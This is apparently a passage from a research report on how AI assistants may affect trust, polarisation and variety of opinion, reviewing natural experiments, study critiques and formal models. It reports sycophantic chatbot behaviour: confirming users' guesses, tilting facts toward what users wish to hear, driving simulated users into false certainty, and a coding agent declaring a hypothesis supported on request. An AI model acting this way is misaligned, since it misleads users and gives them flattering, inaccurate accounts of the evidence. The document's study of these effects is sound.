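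*The Fox News Effect* (DellaVigna and Kaplan, 2007) compared changes in voting between towns that got Fox News and towns that didn't. The conservative channel started in October 1996, and by November 2000 cable companies in about a fifth of American towns carried it. Across 9,256 towns, the Republican share of the presidential vote rose by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points more between 1996 and 2000 where Fox News was available. Once DellaVigna and Kaplan controlled for the characteristics of the towns and their cable systems, the channel's availability looked close to random. That, together with the thousands of towns compared, makes this a very strong natural experiment.

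Facebook's launch provided another natural experiment, because the site opened to American colleges in batches from 2004. *Social Media and Mental Health* (Braghieri, Levy and Makarin, 2022) compared students' answers to a long-running health survey at colleges that had Facebook and colleges still waiting for it. Facebook's arrival worsened an index of mental health by about 0.085 standard deviations. The index covers everyone surveyed at a college, including students who never joined Facebook, whom a deactivation trial can't cover. However, a simple analysis of a staggered launch can be biased. Once the late colleges join, it uses the early ones as their comparison group, which distorts the estimate if Facebook's effect is still growing at the early colleges. Newer statistical methods avoid this.

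The most relevant study on trust in institutions is *3G Internet and Confidence in Government* (Guriev, Melnikov and Zhuravskaya, 2021). It combined data on the spread of fast mobile internet with surveys of about 840,000 people in 116 countries between 2008 and 2017. On average, approval of the government fell as coverage expanded, but only where the state did not censor the internet. The effect was stronger where the state censored the traditional press. People's views of corruption also responded more to real revelations, such as the Panama Papers, in regions with coverage. At least part of this loss of confidence therefore looks deserved by O'Neill's standard.

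When a technology reaches every place at about the same time, researchers can still compare heavy users with light users. Boxell, Gentzkow and Shapiro (2017), in *Greater Internet use is not associated with faster growth in political polarization among US demographic groups*, found that polarisation grew faster among Americans over 65 than among those aged 18 to 39. If the internet were the main cause, polarisation should have grown fastest among the young, who use the internet most.

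That is evidence against blaming the internet, but it isn't conclusive. Older Americans watch more cable news, which may have polarised them for separate reasons, and they can also be affected by what other people read online. The same comparison would be even weaker for AI. In Pew's 2026 survey, ChatGPT use was 29 points higher among adults under 50 than among older adults. If using ChatGPT lowered the share of users who trust strangers by 2 points, the gap in trust between the age groups would change by only 0.29 × 2 = 0.58 points, and ordinary generational change could easily hide that.

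### Italy's four weeks without ChatGPT

On 31 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority acted against ChatGPT on privacy grounds, and OpenAI cut off users in the country. OpenAI restored access on 28 April. For four weeks, Italians had no official access to a service that people in France and Austria could still use.

Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, studied the first days of Italy's ChatGPT ban using data from GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They compared 1,786 users in Italy with 6,407 in Austria and France. Among programmers who listed an employer or another organisation, the daily chance of releasing a new version of some software fell by about half for two working days, then recovered. No other measure clearly changed, and programmers without a listed organisation were unaffected. One striking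 result among several outcomes and groups is weak evidence, and a 2024 version of the study found no significant overall effect on output, according to Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*.

The better evidence is about how people got around the ban. A virtual private network (VPN) makes a user appear to be in another country. Kreitmeir and Raschky used other EU countries to predict how much Italians would have searched for VPNs on Google without the ban. On a scale from 0 to 100, actual searches were 52 points above the prediction on the first working day and averaged 21 points above it over the week. Use of Tor bridges, which are hard-to-block entrances to a network for anonymous browsing, rose by about 9%.

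Bonabi and colleagues followed 88,022 GitHub users in Italy, France and Portugal for sixteen weeks. During Italy's ChatGPT ban, Italian users' code contributions fell by 6.4% relative to the other two countries, and by 15% among the least experienced. They also counted how often people reviewed each other's code, reported problems or joined discussions, which has some bearing on cohesion. These exchanges became 2.8% less frequent, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. If programmers consult ChatGPT when they would otherwise consult each other, the exchanges should have become more frequent.

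These exchanges were 9.6% more frequent after the ban than before it, which the study presents as a benefit of access to ChatGPT. But Italians had access in both periods, so access alone can't explain the difference. Something else may have changed in Italy that spring, or programmers may have been catching up on postponed work.

Bonabi and colleagues argue that VPNs mattered little, because the results were similar in the first week, before many people would have adopted one. But the jump in searches on the first working day suggests that Italians adopted them sooner. Bonabi and colleagues also rule out a switch to Bard, Llama or Claude, none of which was yet available in Italy. However, Microsoft had begun offering a chatbot built on an OpenAI model in its Bing search engine that February.

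Neither study measured trust, and it would be difficult to measure it retrospectively. Suppose that 10% of Italian adults used ChatGPT in April 2023, that half of them got around the ban, and that losing access changed trust by 0.1 SD among the rest (all three figures are invented). The national average would move by 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005 SD. A survey would also need to have been running in both Italy and a comparison country during the right weeks.

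A ban is an especially poor test of how ChatGPT affects trust in institutions, because an institution imposes the ban. Some Italians probably resented the regulator for taking ChatGPT away, and others were probably glad that it was protecting their data. Either reaction would show up in the formula as an effect of living without ChatGPT.

### Outages, updates and school bans

An outage carries no political message, and its timing is usually accidental, though outages caused by heavy demand tend to fall on busy days. But a large outage hits ChatGPT's users in every country at once, so a researcher would have to compare them with people who normally use another assistant, or compare places where it happened in the middle of the working day with places where it happened at night.

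Most outages last only hours, so they are unlikely to change anyone's opinion of strangers. Researchers can learn more from what people do during those hours. If assistants displace human company, as Zhao and colleagues think, messages between colleagues should increase when ChatGPT goes down, unless people simply switch to Gemini. A company with records of internal messages could check this without recruiting participants.

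Model updates last longer. When OpenAI released the sycophantic version of GPT-4o, a researcher could have measured the change in how ChatGPT users felt about the people around them and subtracted the change among Claude and Gemini users. That requires a survey that interviews people every day and records which assistant they use, and the large trust surveys do neither. Even with such a survey, trust had very little time to change because the update lasted only a few days. An update that stays in place for months gives an effect longer to develop, but competitors will release their own updates in that time, so the comparison group's exposure changes too.

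The school bans of 2026 may be more useful. Education Week's *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything* (2026) reported that the two largest American school districts announced restrictions on students' use of generative AI that September. New York City's ban covers elementary and middle schools, while Los Angeles announced a moratorium for all students, so high-school students lost permission to use AI only in Los Angeles. A researcher could subtract the change among New York's high-school students from the change among those in Los Angeles. Younger students face a ban in both cities, so if the difference between cities were similar for them, something other than the high-school ban would probably explain it.

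Both districts already survey their students every year, which should provide figures from before the bans. But a school can't stop a student from using ChatGPT at home, and the students who rely on it most may be the least affected. With only two cities, whatever else happens to teenagers in Los Angeles that year will look like an effect of the moratorium. Both districts have also recently restricted phones, at different times, which could easily affect how much students talk to each other. A study of dozens of smaller districts with different policies would be more convincing.

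### Did ChatGPT polarise a politics forum?

The launch of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 is the obvious event to study, but it has no clear comparison group. In *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse*, Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues (2026) used the previous year as the comparison. They collected 6.9 million comments from Reddit's largest political forum. They measured how the comments changed from before to after 30 November in the winter of 2022–23, then subtracted the change around the same date a year earlier.

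Wang and colleagues scored each comment's slant by counting phrases that one party used more than the other in Congress in 2021. "Gun violence" counts as liberal and "gas prices" as conservative. Relative to the year before, comments by liberal authors moved 0.0030 in the liberal direction after the launch, and those by conservative authors moved 0.0026 in the conservative direction. Hostility fell in both groups. They conclude that ChatGPT made the forum more polarised and more polite. They attribute the polarisation to sycophancy, because comments that looked AI-written tended to echo the slant of whatever they replied to.

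The shift of 0.0030 is about 0.09 standard deviations of all comment scores. They describe it as large, equivalent to moving a middling liberal comment into the most extreme 30%. That comparison exaggerates the shift because at least half of all comments have no net slant and score exactly zero, so even a tiny change moves a comment past many others.

The more serious problem is how the study identified liberals. It classified commenters by the average slant of their comments between 1 June and 1 December 2021, a period that includes the comparison year's entire "before" window, September to November 2021.

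Someone with no particular leaning might happen to write about gun violence several times that autumn, and the study would classify them as liberal. If they wrote about other things in December, their score would return to zero, and a "liberal" author would appear to have moved towards the centre without any change of mind. Statisticians call this regression to the mean, and it happens whenever researchers select people for an extreme score on a noisy measure and then measure them again. In the launch year, both windows come long after the classification period, so there is no such movement. Subtracting the comparison year's false move to the centre therefore makes authors in the launch year appear to move to the extremes.

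Wang and colleagues do not discuss this possibility. It is an inference from their published coefficients, which fit it closely. Among liberal authors, slant changed by +0.0029 in the comparison year. Adding the estimated effect of −0.0030 gives a launch-year change of −0.0001, which is practically zero. Among conservative authors, the comparison-year change was −0.0029 and the estimated effect was +0.0026, so the launch-year change was −0.0003, a slight move towards the centre. Almost all of the reported polarisation comes from changes in the winter before ChatGPT existed.

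The study includes placebo tests with the event date set a year earlier, six months earlier, and at the midterm elections of 8 November 2022. The next table splits each result into its two parts, assuming that every test used the preceding year for comparison, as the main analysis did.

| Date tested | Liberal authors, year before | Liberal authors, year tested | Conservative authors, year before | Conservative authors, year tested |
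|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 November 2022 (ChatGPT's launch) | +0.0029 | −0.0001 | −0.0029 | −0.0003 |
| 30 November 2021 | −0.0003 | +0.0030 | −0.0001 | −0.0031 |
| 30 May 2022 | −0.0033 | +0.0003 | +0.0018 | −0.0002 |
| 8 November 2022 (midterms) | +0.0009 | 0.0000 | +0.0003 | −0.0001 |

All the large changes occur in 2021, at the edges of the classification period. Authors appear to become more partisan around 30 May, as the period begins, and less partisan around 30 November, as it ends. The midterm test compares weeks that are either all inside the period or all outside it, and shows very little change. There is also no regular December lull that ChatGPT might have interrupted, since the winter of 2020–21 shows almost no change.

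Wang and colleagues read the reversed signs in the two earlier tests as evidence that the forum was not already polarising. This is a fair reading of the signs, but a placebo test should find an effect near zero, and these found effects as large as the main one. Regression to the mean would produce both the reversed signs and the large effects.

Other results support the same conclusion. The apparent polarisation was almost four times as large among commenters who had written little, and it was largest among the most extreme commenters. The study interprets the first pattern as a sign that occasional commenters used ChatGPT more. But an average based on a handful of comments is also noisier, and extreme scores tend to move further back toward the average when measured again. The phrase count is a very noisy measure in any case, since its correlation with seven other automated measures of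 political slant never exceeds about 0.03.

Even the evidence that occasional commenters took up ChatGPT has this problem. The study reports that less active liberals' comments became about 3 words longer relative to the year before, as one would expect from AI-written text, but this is because they shortened by 0.2 words after the launch and by 3.2 words in the comparison year. Long comments have more room for partisan phrases, so the classification probably selected people who had been unusually wordy that autumn.

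ChatGPT may still have affected the forum. Wang and colleagues have the data to classify authors on comments from before September 2021 and rerun the analysis, which would do much to settle the question.

The fall in hostility did take place in the winter after the launch, but it was small, about 0.03 SD. The "before" window in 2022 covers the last two months of a midterm campaign, while 2021 had no national election, so people may simply have calmed down once the voting was over. Wang and colleagues tested whether the midterms explained the change in slant, but their date tests do not cover hostility.

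They suggest that polite AI-written comments changed the forum's norms, so that human authors became politer too. Their evidence is that hostility also fell in comments that a detector classified as human, and that it fell most among active authors, whose writing showed little sign of AI. The end of an election campaign would produce both patterns even if ChatGPT had no effect. The detector's reliability is also doubtful, because it gave the average comment a 29% chance of being human even though three of the study's four time windows came before ChatGPT's launch.

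### The same launch with better controls

Another study of Reddit shows how much a comparison group and a long series of placebo tests can add. In *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT*, Ibrahim and Zaki (2026) asked whether people stopped taking their questions to strangers once a chatbot could answer them. This bears on cohesion because asking for and giving help is one of the ordinary ways strangers come to rely on each other.

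The study counted monthly posts in 26 Reddit communities that offer practical advice on subjects such as law, tax and car repairs. It compared them with posts in 90 hobby communities, such as knitting and houseplants, where a chatbot is a poorer substitute. Both groups cover the same months, so anything that affected Reddit as a whole cancels out. The study also compared December 2022 to May 2023 with the same six months a year earlier.

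Posts in the advice communities rose by 5.1% relative to the hobby communities, with a 95% interval from a fall of 3.4% to a rise of about 14%. Earlier studies reported falls of 8.3% in Reddit advice communities and of 14% to 25% on Stack Overflow, a website for programming questions.

Ibrahim and Zaki then repeated the calculation at 66 dates before ChatGPT existed. For the advice communities, the average result was −0.4%, so they had been keeping pace with the hobby communities. The method failed for other groups. Posts in six communities devoted to idle curiosity, such as one where people ask for simple explanations, fell by 18% after the launch (p = 0.002). But these communities had already been losing about 18% a year against the hobby communities for at least five years, so the drop is not good evidence that ChatGPT had an effect.

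This drift may explain why published estimates disagree. Several earlier studies compared a community with itself a year before, as Wang and colleagues did. That comparison can't separate an effect of ChatGPT from a trend already under way.

Totals could also have stayed steady despite a loss of human authors if chatbots were writing the missing posts. Ibrahim and Zaki ran detection software on 274,411 posts and compared average scores between groups and periods, so that any constant error in the software would cancel out. By 2024–25, the share of AI-written posts had risen by 2 to 3 percentage points more in the advice communities than in the hobby communities. That difference would have to be about 5.1 points to hide an 8.3% decline. They found no extra rise in AI-written replies in the advice communities, although the software could not recognise replies written by some of the newer models.

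The researchers decline to interpret the finding that matters most for trust. In 29 communities where people look for sympathy, for example after a bereavement or a divorce, posts fell by about 2% relative to the hobby groups. At the placebo dates, posts in these communities had risen by 11% on average, so the fall might suggest that some people had begun confiding in ChatGPT instead. But the placebo results ranged from a fall of 17% to a rise of 27%, so a 2% fall was not unusual.

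The main result has limits too. The placebo estimates for the advice communities vary somewhat more than the published interval implies, so a cautious reader might rule out only falls larger than about 7%. The result also covers only the first six months, early in ChatGPT's spread. A longer comparison, up to late 2025, found a 24% rise, but Google had meanwhile signed a licensing deal with Reddit and added AI summaries to its search results, and either could have changed how many people arrived with a question. Public posts also don't show whether people ask their friends less.

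### Why television was easier to study

In Java, television reception depended partly on mountains, whose location had nothing to do with trust. Cable companies decided separately whether to carry Fox News, and Facebook opened to colleges in batches. These differences in access let researchers compare people with and without each medium. ChatGPT, however, became available on the web on a single day to nearly anyone with an internet connection. The main exceptions were countries such as China, Russia and North Korea, which differ from the rest in so many ways that affect trust that a comparison could not isolate ChatGPT's effect.

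Later launches were more staggered but came too late to be of much use for measuring the effect of AI assistants. Google's Bard reached the European Union in July 2023 and Anthropic's Claude in May 2024, both well after their first release elsewhere. Europeans already had ChatGPT by then, so comparing places with and without the new assistant would measure the effect of having one more to choose from.

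Without a staggered arrival, exposure depends mostly on people's own choices. People took up ChatGPT because they were curious, had essays to write, or worked with someone who recommended it, and any of these may go along with a change in how they view other people. Parallel trends are therefore much less believable for users and non-users than for towns whose cable companies made different choices.

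The number of separate comparisons also matters. DellaVigna and Kaplan compared thousands of towns, so chance local differences averaged out. Italy's ban affected only one country, so surveying more Italians makes the estimate of Italy's change more precise but can't show whether the ban or some other event in Italy caused it.

Italians could get around the ban in a few minutes with a VPN, whereas people without a television signal had few ways to get one. The unexposed group is also shrinking, and because of ambient exposure, even a well-chosen comparison group has received some of the treatment.

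The most promising remaining comparisons are between institutions. Universities buy campus-wide licences in different years, and hospitals and local councils introduce assistants for the public at different times, often because of budgets or expiring contracts. This resembles Facebook's rollout across colleges and could help researchers study trust in institutions, such as whether patients trust a hospital less once an assistant answers its phone. It is less useful for studying trust between people, because most students at universities without a licence already have an assistant on their phones.

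## From effects on individuals to effects on a society

Even if researchers measured exactly how AI affected every participant in a trial, they could still get its effect on society wrong. Multiplying the average effect on users by the share of people who use AI gives the right answer only if one person's use doesn't affect anyone else and only the average matters, and probably neither is true of trust between people.

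### When one person's use affects another

Suppose that half the adults in a town use AI. Using it lowers each user's trust in other people by 1 point on a 100-point scale, perhaps because users ask fewer favours of their neighbours. Other people's use lowers everyone's trust by a further 2 points, because nobody can tell any more whether a friend wrote a letter of condolence or a councillor wrote a reply. Trust therefore falls by 3 points among users and 2 points among non-users, and the town's average falls by

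0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 2 = 2.5 points.

A trial that randomly chose who used AI within this town would show a difference of 1 point between users and non-users. Even with flawless randomisation and honest answers, it would miss three-fifths of the fall in the town's average trust. It could also get the direction of the effect wrong. If personal use raised trust by 1 point and other people's use still lowered it by 2, the trial would show a gain of 1 point while the town's average fell by 1.5.

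The 2-point fall comes from ambient exposure, which both groups in the trial share, so researchers need towns with different amounts of AI use to detect it. Two-stage randomisation creates these towns. Researchers first randomly assign each town a share of adults who will use AI, then randomly choose which adults will use it. The next table extends the example to four kinds of town, assuming that other people's use lowers trust by 4 points multiplied by the share of adults who use AI.

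| Share using AI | Fall among users | Fall among non-users | Average fall | Gap between users and non-users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | no users | 0 | 0 | none |
| 25% | 2 | 1 | 1.25 | 1 |
| 50% | 3 | 2 | 2.5 | 1 |
| 75% | 4 | 3 | 3.75 | 1 |

The gap between users and non-users is 1 point in every town that has both, so repeating the ordinary trial in more towns would not reveal the problem. Comparing non-users in different towns does reveal it, and comparing the towns' averages gives the aggregate effect. Including towns with several different shares of users also shows whether the effect grows steadily as the share rises. It may not, because a council might read residents' letters with the same care until AI wrote most of them, and then stop reading them carefully.

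*Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?* (Crépon, Duflo and colleagues, 2013) used this design in 235 French labour markets to test job-search help for educated young people. Those who received help were more likely to find a stable job, but the comparison between areas suggested that part of this gain came at the expense of job seekers who received none.

The design is expensive because its precision depends mainly on the number of towns. Suppose a town's average trust typically moves by about 2 points between surveys for local reasons, such as a factory closing. A comparison of ten towns with ten others would then have a 95% interval of about 1.75 points on either side of the estimate. A fall of 2.5 points would stand out, but one of 1.25 would not. As with Italy's ChatGPT ban, surveying more people in each place wouldn't help much. Researchers would need four times as many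 towns to halve the interval.

Researchers also can't keep AI out of a town any more. They could hand out subscriptions and training to raise use from a half to three-quarters of residents, but that would measure only the effect of the increase. Comparing towns also misses the effects of anything that reaches every town alike, such as national news or a large insurer's automated decisions. Schools and workplaces may be more practical units than towns, since people there deal mostly with each other. In a trial like the one among students in Benin, researchers could assign whole halls of residence, so that roommates would be in the same group.

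### Errors that many people share

When many people make the same mistakes, their collective judgment can get worse without any change in their average accuracy. Suppose that 101 people vote on a factual question, such as whether crime rose last year, and that each is right 60% of the time. If they judge independently, the majority is right about 98% of the time, because 51 or more of them will rarely be wrong on the same question. If all 101 take their answer from one assistant that is right 60% of the time, the majority is also right only 60% of the time. Both groups would get the same average score on a test of individual knowledge.

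A minority of users is enough to cause much of the loss in accuracy. If 20 of the 101 people rely on the assistant and the other 81 judge independently, the majority is right only about 73% of the time. The 20 votes are hardly needed when the assistant is right, but when it is wrong, at least 51 of the other 81 people have to be right to outvote them, which happens only about a third of the time. Once 51 people rely on the assistant, the majority always matches its answer.

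Real voters were not independent even before chatbots, though, because they read the same newspapers and shared prejudices. An assistant that was right 99% of the time would also do better than the 101 independent voters. So a researcher needs to know both how accurate assistants are and whether their mistakes coincide.

Consulting a second assistant helps only if it makes different errors from the first. During Japan's general election of February 2026, researchers gave profiles of hypothetical voters to five AI models from three companies and asked which of the eleven parties each voter should support. Stanford FSI's *Voters Increasingly Use AI as Political Advisor* (2026) reports that all five overwhelmingly directed profiles with left-leaning policy positions to the Japanese Communist Party. The researchers attribute this to the sources the models could access. A left-leaning voter who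 checked one chatbot's advice against another's would probably have found agreement and taken it for confirmation.

Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt (2026), in *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction*, add that most users rely on ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude, so an update to these models could shift many people's beliefs in one direction at once. Their argument is conceptual, but parts of it are easy to check. Researchers can ask several assistants questions with known answers and count how often they get the same questions wrong. If two assistants are each wrong on 10% of questions and their errors are independent, both would be wrong on about 1%. If both are wrong on the same 6%, they share most of their mistakes.

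### How to measure variety

A population can also lose variety on questions that have no right answer. The simplest measure of variety in views is the standard deviation. If everyone rates a policy at 50 out of 100, or half rate it at 0 and half at 100, the average is 50 in both cases, but the standard deviation is 0 in the first and 50 in the second. The standard deviation doesn't show whether people with different views mix or form separate groups. To measure that, *EASE Configuration Facilitates A Reproducible Science of LLM Social Simulations* (2026) uses the correlation between each simulated person's belief and the beliefs of that person's neighbours. A survey could approximate this by asking respondents what their friends think.

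For wording and ideas, researchers use software that turns each text into a long list of numbers, called an embedding. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The usual measure of how close two lists **a** and **b** are is the cosine of the angle between them:

similarity = (**a** · **b**) / (|**a**| |**b**|)

The cosine similarity of two texts equals 1 when the lists of numbers representing them point in the same direction and 0 when the lists are at right angles. Researchers can average it over all pairs of texts, or compare each text with the average of all the others. A higher average means the texts are less varied.

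Jaccard similarity is a suitable measure for comparing sources. It is the number of items that two lists share divided by the number of distinct items across both. If one person's answer cites Reuters, the BBC and Wikipedia, and another's cites the BBC, Wikipedia and the New York Times, the answers share two of four sources, so the similarity is 0.5.

Assistants do seem to differ in the sources they use. Miyazaki and Thompson (2026), in *Inside AI's election news diet*, traced what five models searched for, found and cited when asked about that year's Senate races. Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, favoured the New York Times, while Claude relied on Wikipedia. A population that split its questions evenly among the five would get more varied sources than one in which nearly everyone used the same assistant.

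### Evidence that AI use narrows variety

Most of the evidence concerns writing and ideas, not political or moral views. *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (2026) reports a preregistered experiment in which people wrote metaphors, and compares each metaphor with the average of the others written for the same scenario. When AI supplied the ideas, the metaphors became more alike. Mixing people of different language backgrounds added variety, which persisted with AI assistance only when people still came up with the ideas themselves. The effect of assistants on variety may therefore depend more on which parts of the work people delegate than on how often they use an assistant.

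*How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026), which analyses 44 years of papers from a conference on human–computer interaction, summarises several earlier experiments with similar results. Doshi and Hauser found that ideas from a model made individual stories better but more similar to each other. Anderson and colleagues found that people who used a model to generate ideas converged as a group, even though each felt more productive. By contrast, Sourati and colleagues examined 880,000 texts and found that style became more uniform and less complex while the core content stayed the same, so a loss of variety in style doesn't have to mean a loss of variety in opinion.

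The difference between individual and collective effects may be clearest in science. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) cites work by Hao and colleagues in which AI use multiplied individual researchers' output and citations by three to five, while the range of topics that scientists studied shrank. Researchers who adopt AI may have been more productive to begin with, so the increase in output and citations could exaggerate the benefit. The paper also reports that AI-generated peer reviews are already changing the criteria that reviewers apply to all papers, including those written without AI. This is another example of interference, because other people's use of AI can affect whether a scientist's paper is accepted even if that scientist never uses it.

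*Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) points out that most of the research it reviews on variety compares text written entirely by AI with text written entirely by people. This limits what the research can show about society, because real users choose among AI suggestions and rewrite them, which may restore some of the variety.

Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) report a contrary finding in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*. In an earlier project, 73 teams of researchers had analysed the same data to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. Alizadeh and colleagues gave this task to two AI agents that write and execute code, Claude Code and Codex, and ran each agent 20 times. Codex tried an average of 17.9 statistical models per run, about as many as a sample of 20 human teams (15.9 per team), while Claude Code tried 52.9. The agents' estimates were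 mostly close to the human ones, but none of their models exactly matched any human team's.

This is good evidence that agents don't all settle on a single method. But the number of models in each run measures how widely the agent searched in that run, not how much the runs differed from each other. Codex used the same basic technique, ordinary least squares, in 95% of its runs and almost never used a common alternative. Runs that used different methods could also still reach the same conclusion. When Alizadeh and colleagues instructed Claude Code to look for findings that supported the hypothesis, it declared the hypothesis supported in 90% of runs, up from 10%, although the estimates hardly changed.

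### A model of a chatbot that confirms beliefs

Everything so far describes a society at one moment. Effects may also build up over time, because what people ask an assistant depends on what they already believe, and its answer affects what they ask next. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, worked out what such a loop would do to a perfectly rational user. Their user follows Bayes' rule, which raises or lowers confidence in a hypothesis according to how well it predicted the new evidence. The model has four steps:

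1. The user sees some initial evidence, *d*₀, and works out how probable each hypothesis *h* is.
2. The user picks one hypothesis, *h**, at random according to those probabilities, and tells the chatbot.
3. The chatbot gives the user a new example, *d*₁. An unbiased chatbot draws the example from the world as it is. A sycophantic chatbot draws it from the world as it would be if *h** were true.
4. The user takes the example for a fair sample of the world and updates: p(*h* | *d*₀, *d*₁) ∝ p(*d*₁ | *h*) p(*h* | *d*₀).

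Repeating these steps with an unbiased chatbot leads the user to the truth, as long as the truth is among the hypotheses. Batista and Griffiths prove that users' average belief doesn't change when the chatbot is sycophantic.

To see why, suppose everyone in a town is 60% sure that most local people are honest and 40% sure that most are dishonest. A story about a stranger shows honest behaviour 80% of the time if most people are honest and 20% of the time if most are dishonest. The chatbot tells stories to match whatever the user suggests, so the share of users who hear an honest story is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 56%. Bayes' rule raises these users' confidence that most people are honest to 0.48 / 0.56, or about 86%. The other 44% hear a dishonest story, and their confidence falls to 0.12 / 0.44, or about 27%. The average confidence is 0.56 × 86% + 0.44 × 27%, which is still 60%.

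However, individual users' beliefs have changed a lot. Under the model, if they keep asking, about 60% of the town will become almost certain that people are honest and about 40% almost certain that they aren't, whatever the truth is. A survey that reported only average trust would show no change despite this split.

The result holds even if users are neither stubborn nor wishful, but only if they never suspect the chatbot of choosing its stories to suit them and have no other source of information. In a real town, people would compare stories with neighbours who had heard the opposite.

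Batista and Griffiths tested the prediction with 557 people, who played a guessing game with GPT-5.1. Participants first saw the numbers 2-4-6 and had to guess the rule behind them. The rule was that all three numbers are even, but people tend to guess something narrower, such as "increasing by two". In each of three rounds, participants stated a guess, rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100, and received a new sequence from the chatbot.

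| How the chatbot chose sequences | Found the rule | Change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| From a random list of even-number sequences | 29.5% | −56.8 points |
| To contradict the person's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
| To fit the person's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
| Without special instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 points |

The ordinary chatbot had much the same effect as the one instructed to confirm people's guesses. People who used it became more confident, although only about one in 17 found the rule. Confidence fell steeply in the random group, which was largely justified, since seven in ten people in that group still had the wrong rule at the end.

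A fifth group used a chatbot instructed to flatter them, and 11.8% found the rule, no worse than with the ordinary version. The choice of examples therefore seems to matter more than the praise. The evidence is stronger for confidence than for discovery, because the difference in discovery between confirming and contradicting sequences could easily be due to chance (p = 0.14). Solving a five-minute number puzzle is also very different from forming beliefs about one's neighbours.

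### A model of a chatbot that follows wishes

Batista and Griffiths' chatbot goes along with what the user believes. *Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026) models an AI that leans towards what the user would *like* to believe. The AI has better information than the user about some fact that matters for a political choice. Its objective includes both accuracy and how well off the user feels, so it tilts its advice towards the answer the user would welcome. The user then interprets the advice and revises their beliefs.

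The effect on users' beliefs depends on whether they expect the tilt. Suppose the best level of spending on a programme is 50. One user hopes to hear 70 and another hopes to hear 30, so the AI tells the first 55 and the second 45. Users who know about the tilt can correct for it, and both arrive at 50. Users who don't know about it believe what they hear. They now hold different beliefs about a fact because of their political preferences, but the average belief is again unchanged.

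Users who recognize the tilt still lose information, because the AI also makes its messages less responsive to the facts. If it sends nearly the same message whether the best level is 45 or 55, users can't recover the difference by correcting for the tilt. In the model, greater user sophistication can even make the AI's messages worse, although it helps users interpret them.

The model's most surprising result is that AI distorts the facts least for people in echo chambers, whose beliefs and wishes agree, and most for people whose beliefs and wishes conflict. For example, it would distort the facts less for someone who wants a tax cut and already thinks it is affordable than for someone who wants the tax cut but fears that it will cause a deficit. In Egorov and Sonin's *Will Talking Politics with AI Unite or Divide Us?* (2026), a summary for general readers, Egorov suggests that people torn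 in this way are probably the most likely to consult AI. The model also implies that better-informed people get more informative and less slanted advice, so assistants could widen existing gaps in knowledge.

The two models make different predictions about a contented partisan. Batista and Griffiths' chatbot would confirm that person's beliefs, while Egorov and Sonin's would have little effect on them. To study such cases, Egorov and Sonin propose separately varying what users say they believe and what they say they want, and recording how the AI's answers change. They show that this can reveal how much the answers depend on the facts, even when researchers cannot change the facts.

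There is some evidence that assistants tilt their answers towards the user's politics. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (Algorithms+Elections Project, 2026) had 160 ChatGPT users in five American states ask the same election questions in their own accounts just before the midterms, twice with memory on and twice with it off. Two AI judges rated the slant of each answer on a seven-point scale. In the preliminary results, memory moved answers 0.10 SD towards the user's party, or roughly a tenth of a point. ChatGPT recommended a vote outright in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice, so the tilt came mainly from emphasis. But a person's party reflects both beliefs and wishes, so the audit can't show whether ChatGPT was adapting to the user's beliefs or wishes.

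Sycophantic AI doesn't necessarily push its users' views further apart. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Schwardmann, 2026) tested the effect of AI advice on 1,500 people across 30 kinds of decision. The AI was measurably sycophantic, since it flattered people and offered more considerations in favour of what they were already inclined to do. Yet on average its advice moved them away from their initial leanings, contrary to most predictions in a survey of experts. Making the AI more sycophantic weakened this effect. Sycophancy therefore worked in the direction both models predict, but the useful information in the advice outweighed it.

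If people on both sides of a question move towards the middle, their choices become more alike. Schwardmann's result therefore fits the evidence on lost variety better than the fear of a divided public. But the experiment tested advice on single decisions, while the models concern beliefs that people return to repeatedly.

### A simulation of conversations that go wrong

When a model is too complicated to solve with algebra, researchers can run it many times on a computer and count the outcomes. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) did this in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* to study how people become dangerously confident in false beliefs after long conversations with chatbots.

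The simulated user starts undecided between a truth and a falsehood and talks to a chatbot for 100 rounds. In each round, the user voices one of the two, chosen at random according to their current belief. The chatbot looks at two facts, each with a 60% chance of pointing to the truth. It either reports one of them at random or, if it is being sycophantic, makes whichever claim best supports what the user just said, true or not. The user updates by Bayes' rule, assuming the chatbot is impartial.

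A claim that supports the falsehood is 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5 times as likely if the falsehood is true as if it is false, so an undecided user who hears one becomes 60% confident in the falsehood. Once the user has heard twelve more claims for the falsehood than against it, they are over 99% sure of it, which Chandra and colleagues count as a catastrophic spiral. They ran 10,000 conversations for each level of sycophancy. Spirals almost never happened with an impartial chatbot, but were significantly more common even when the chatbot was sycophantic only 10% of the time. When it was always sycophantic, half of the users spiralled.

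Chandra and colleagues then tried two remedies. Restricting the chatbot to true facts made spirals rarer but didn't eliminate them. Each of the two facts has a 40% chance of supporting the falsehood, so at least one does 1 − 0.6² = 64% of the time, and the chatbot can usually encourage a mistaken user without lying. Warning users that the chatbot might be sycophantic also helped, but when it was sycophantic between 10% and 50% of the time, they still spiralled more often than they would have with an impartial chatbot. When it was sycophantic more often than that, they noticed the pattern and discounted what it told them.

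These figures don't estimate how often real people become deluded. Half of the simulated users spiral at full sycophancy because the chatbot echoes whichever opinion they express first, and the researchers gave each opinion an equal chance of coming first. They also chose the other numbers arbitrarily, within a plausible range, but report that different choices leave the overall pattern unchanged. Each simulated user discusses a single question 100 times and has no friends, newspapers or search engine to consult. Running more conversations would make the results more precise only for this simulated user.

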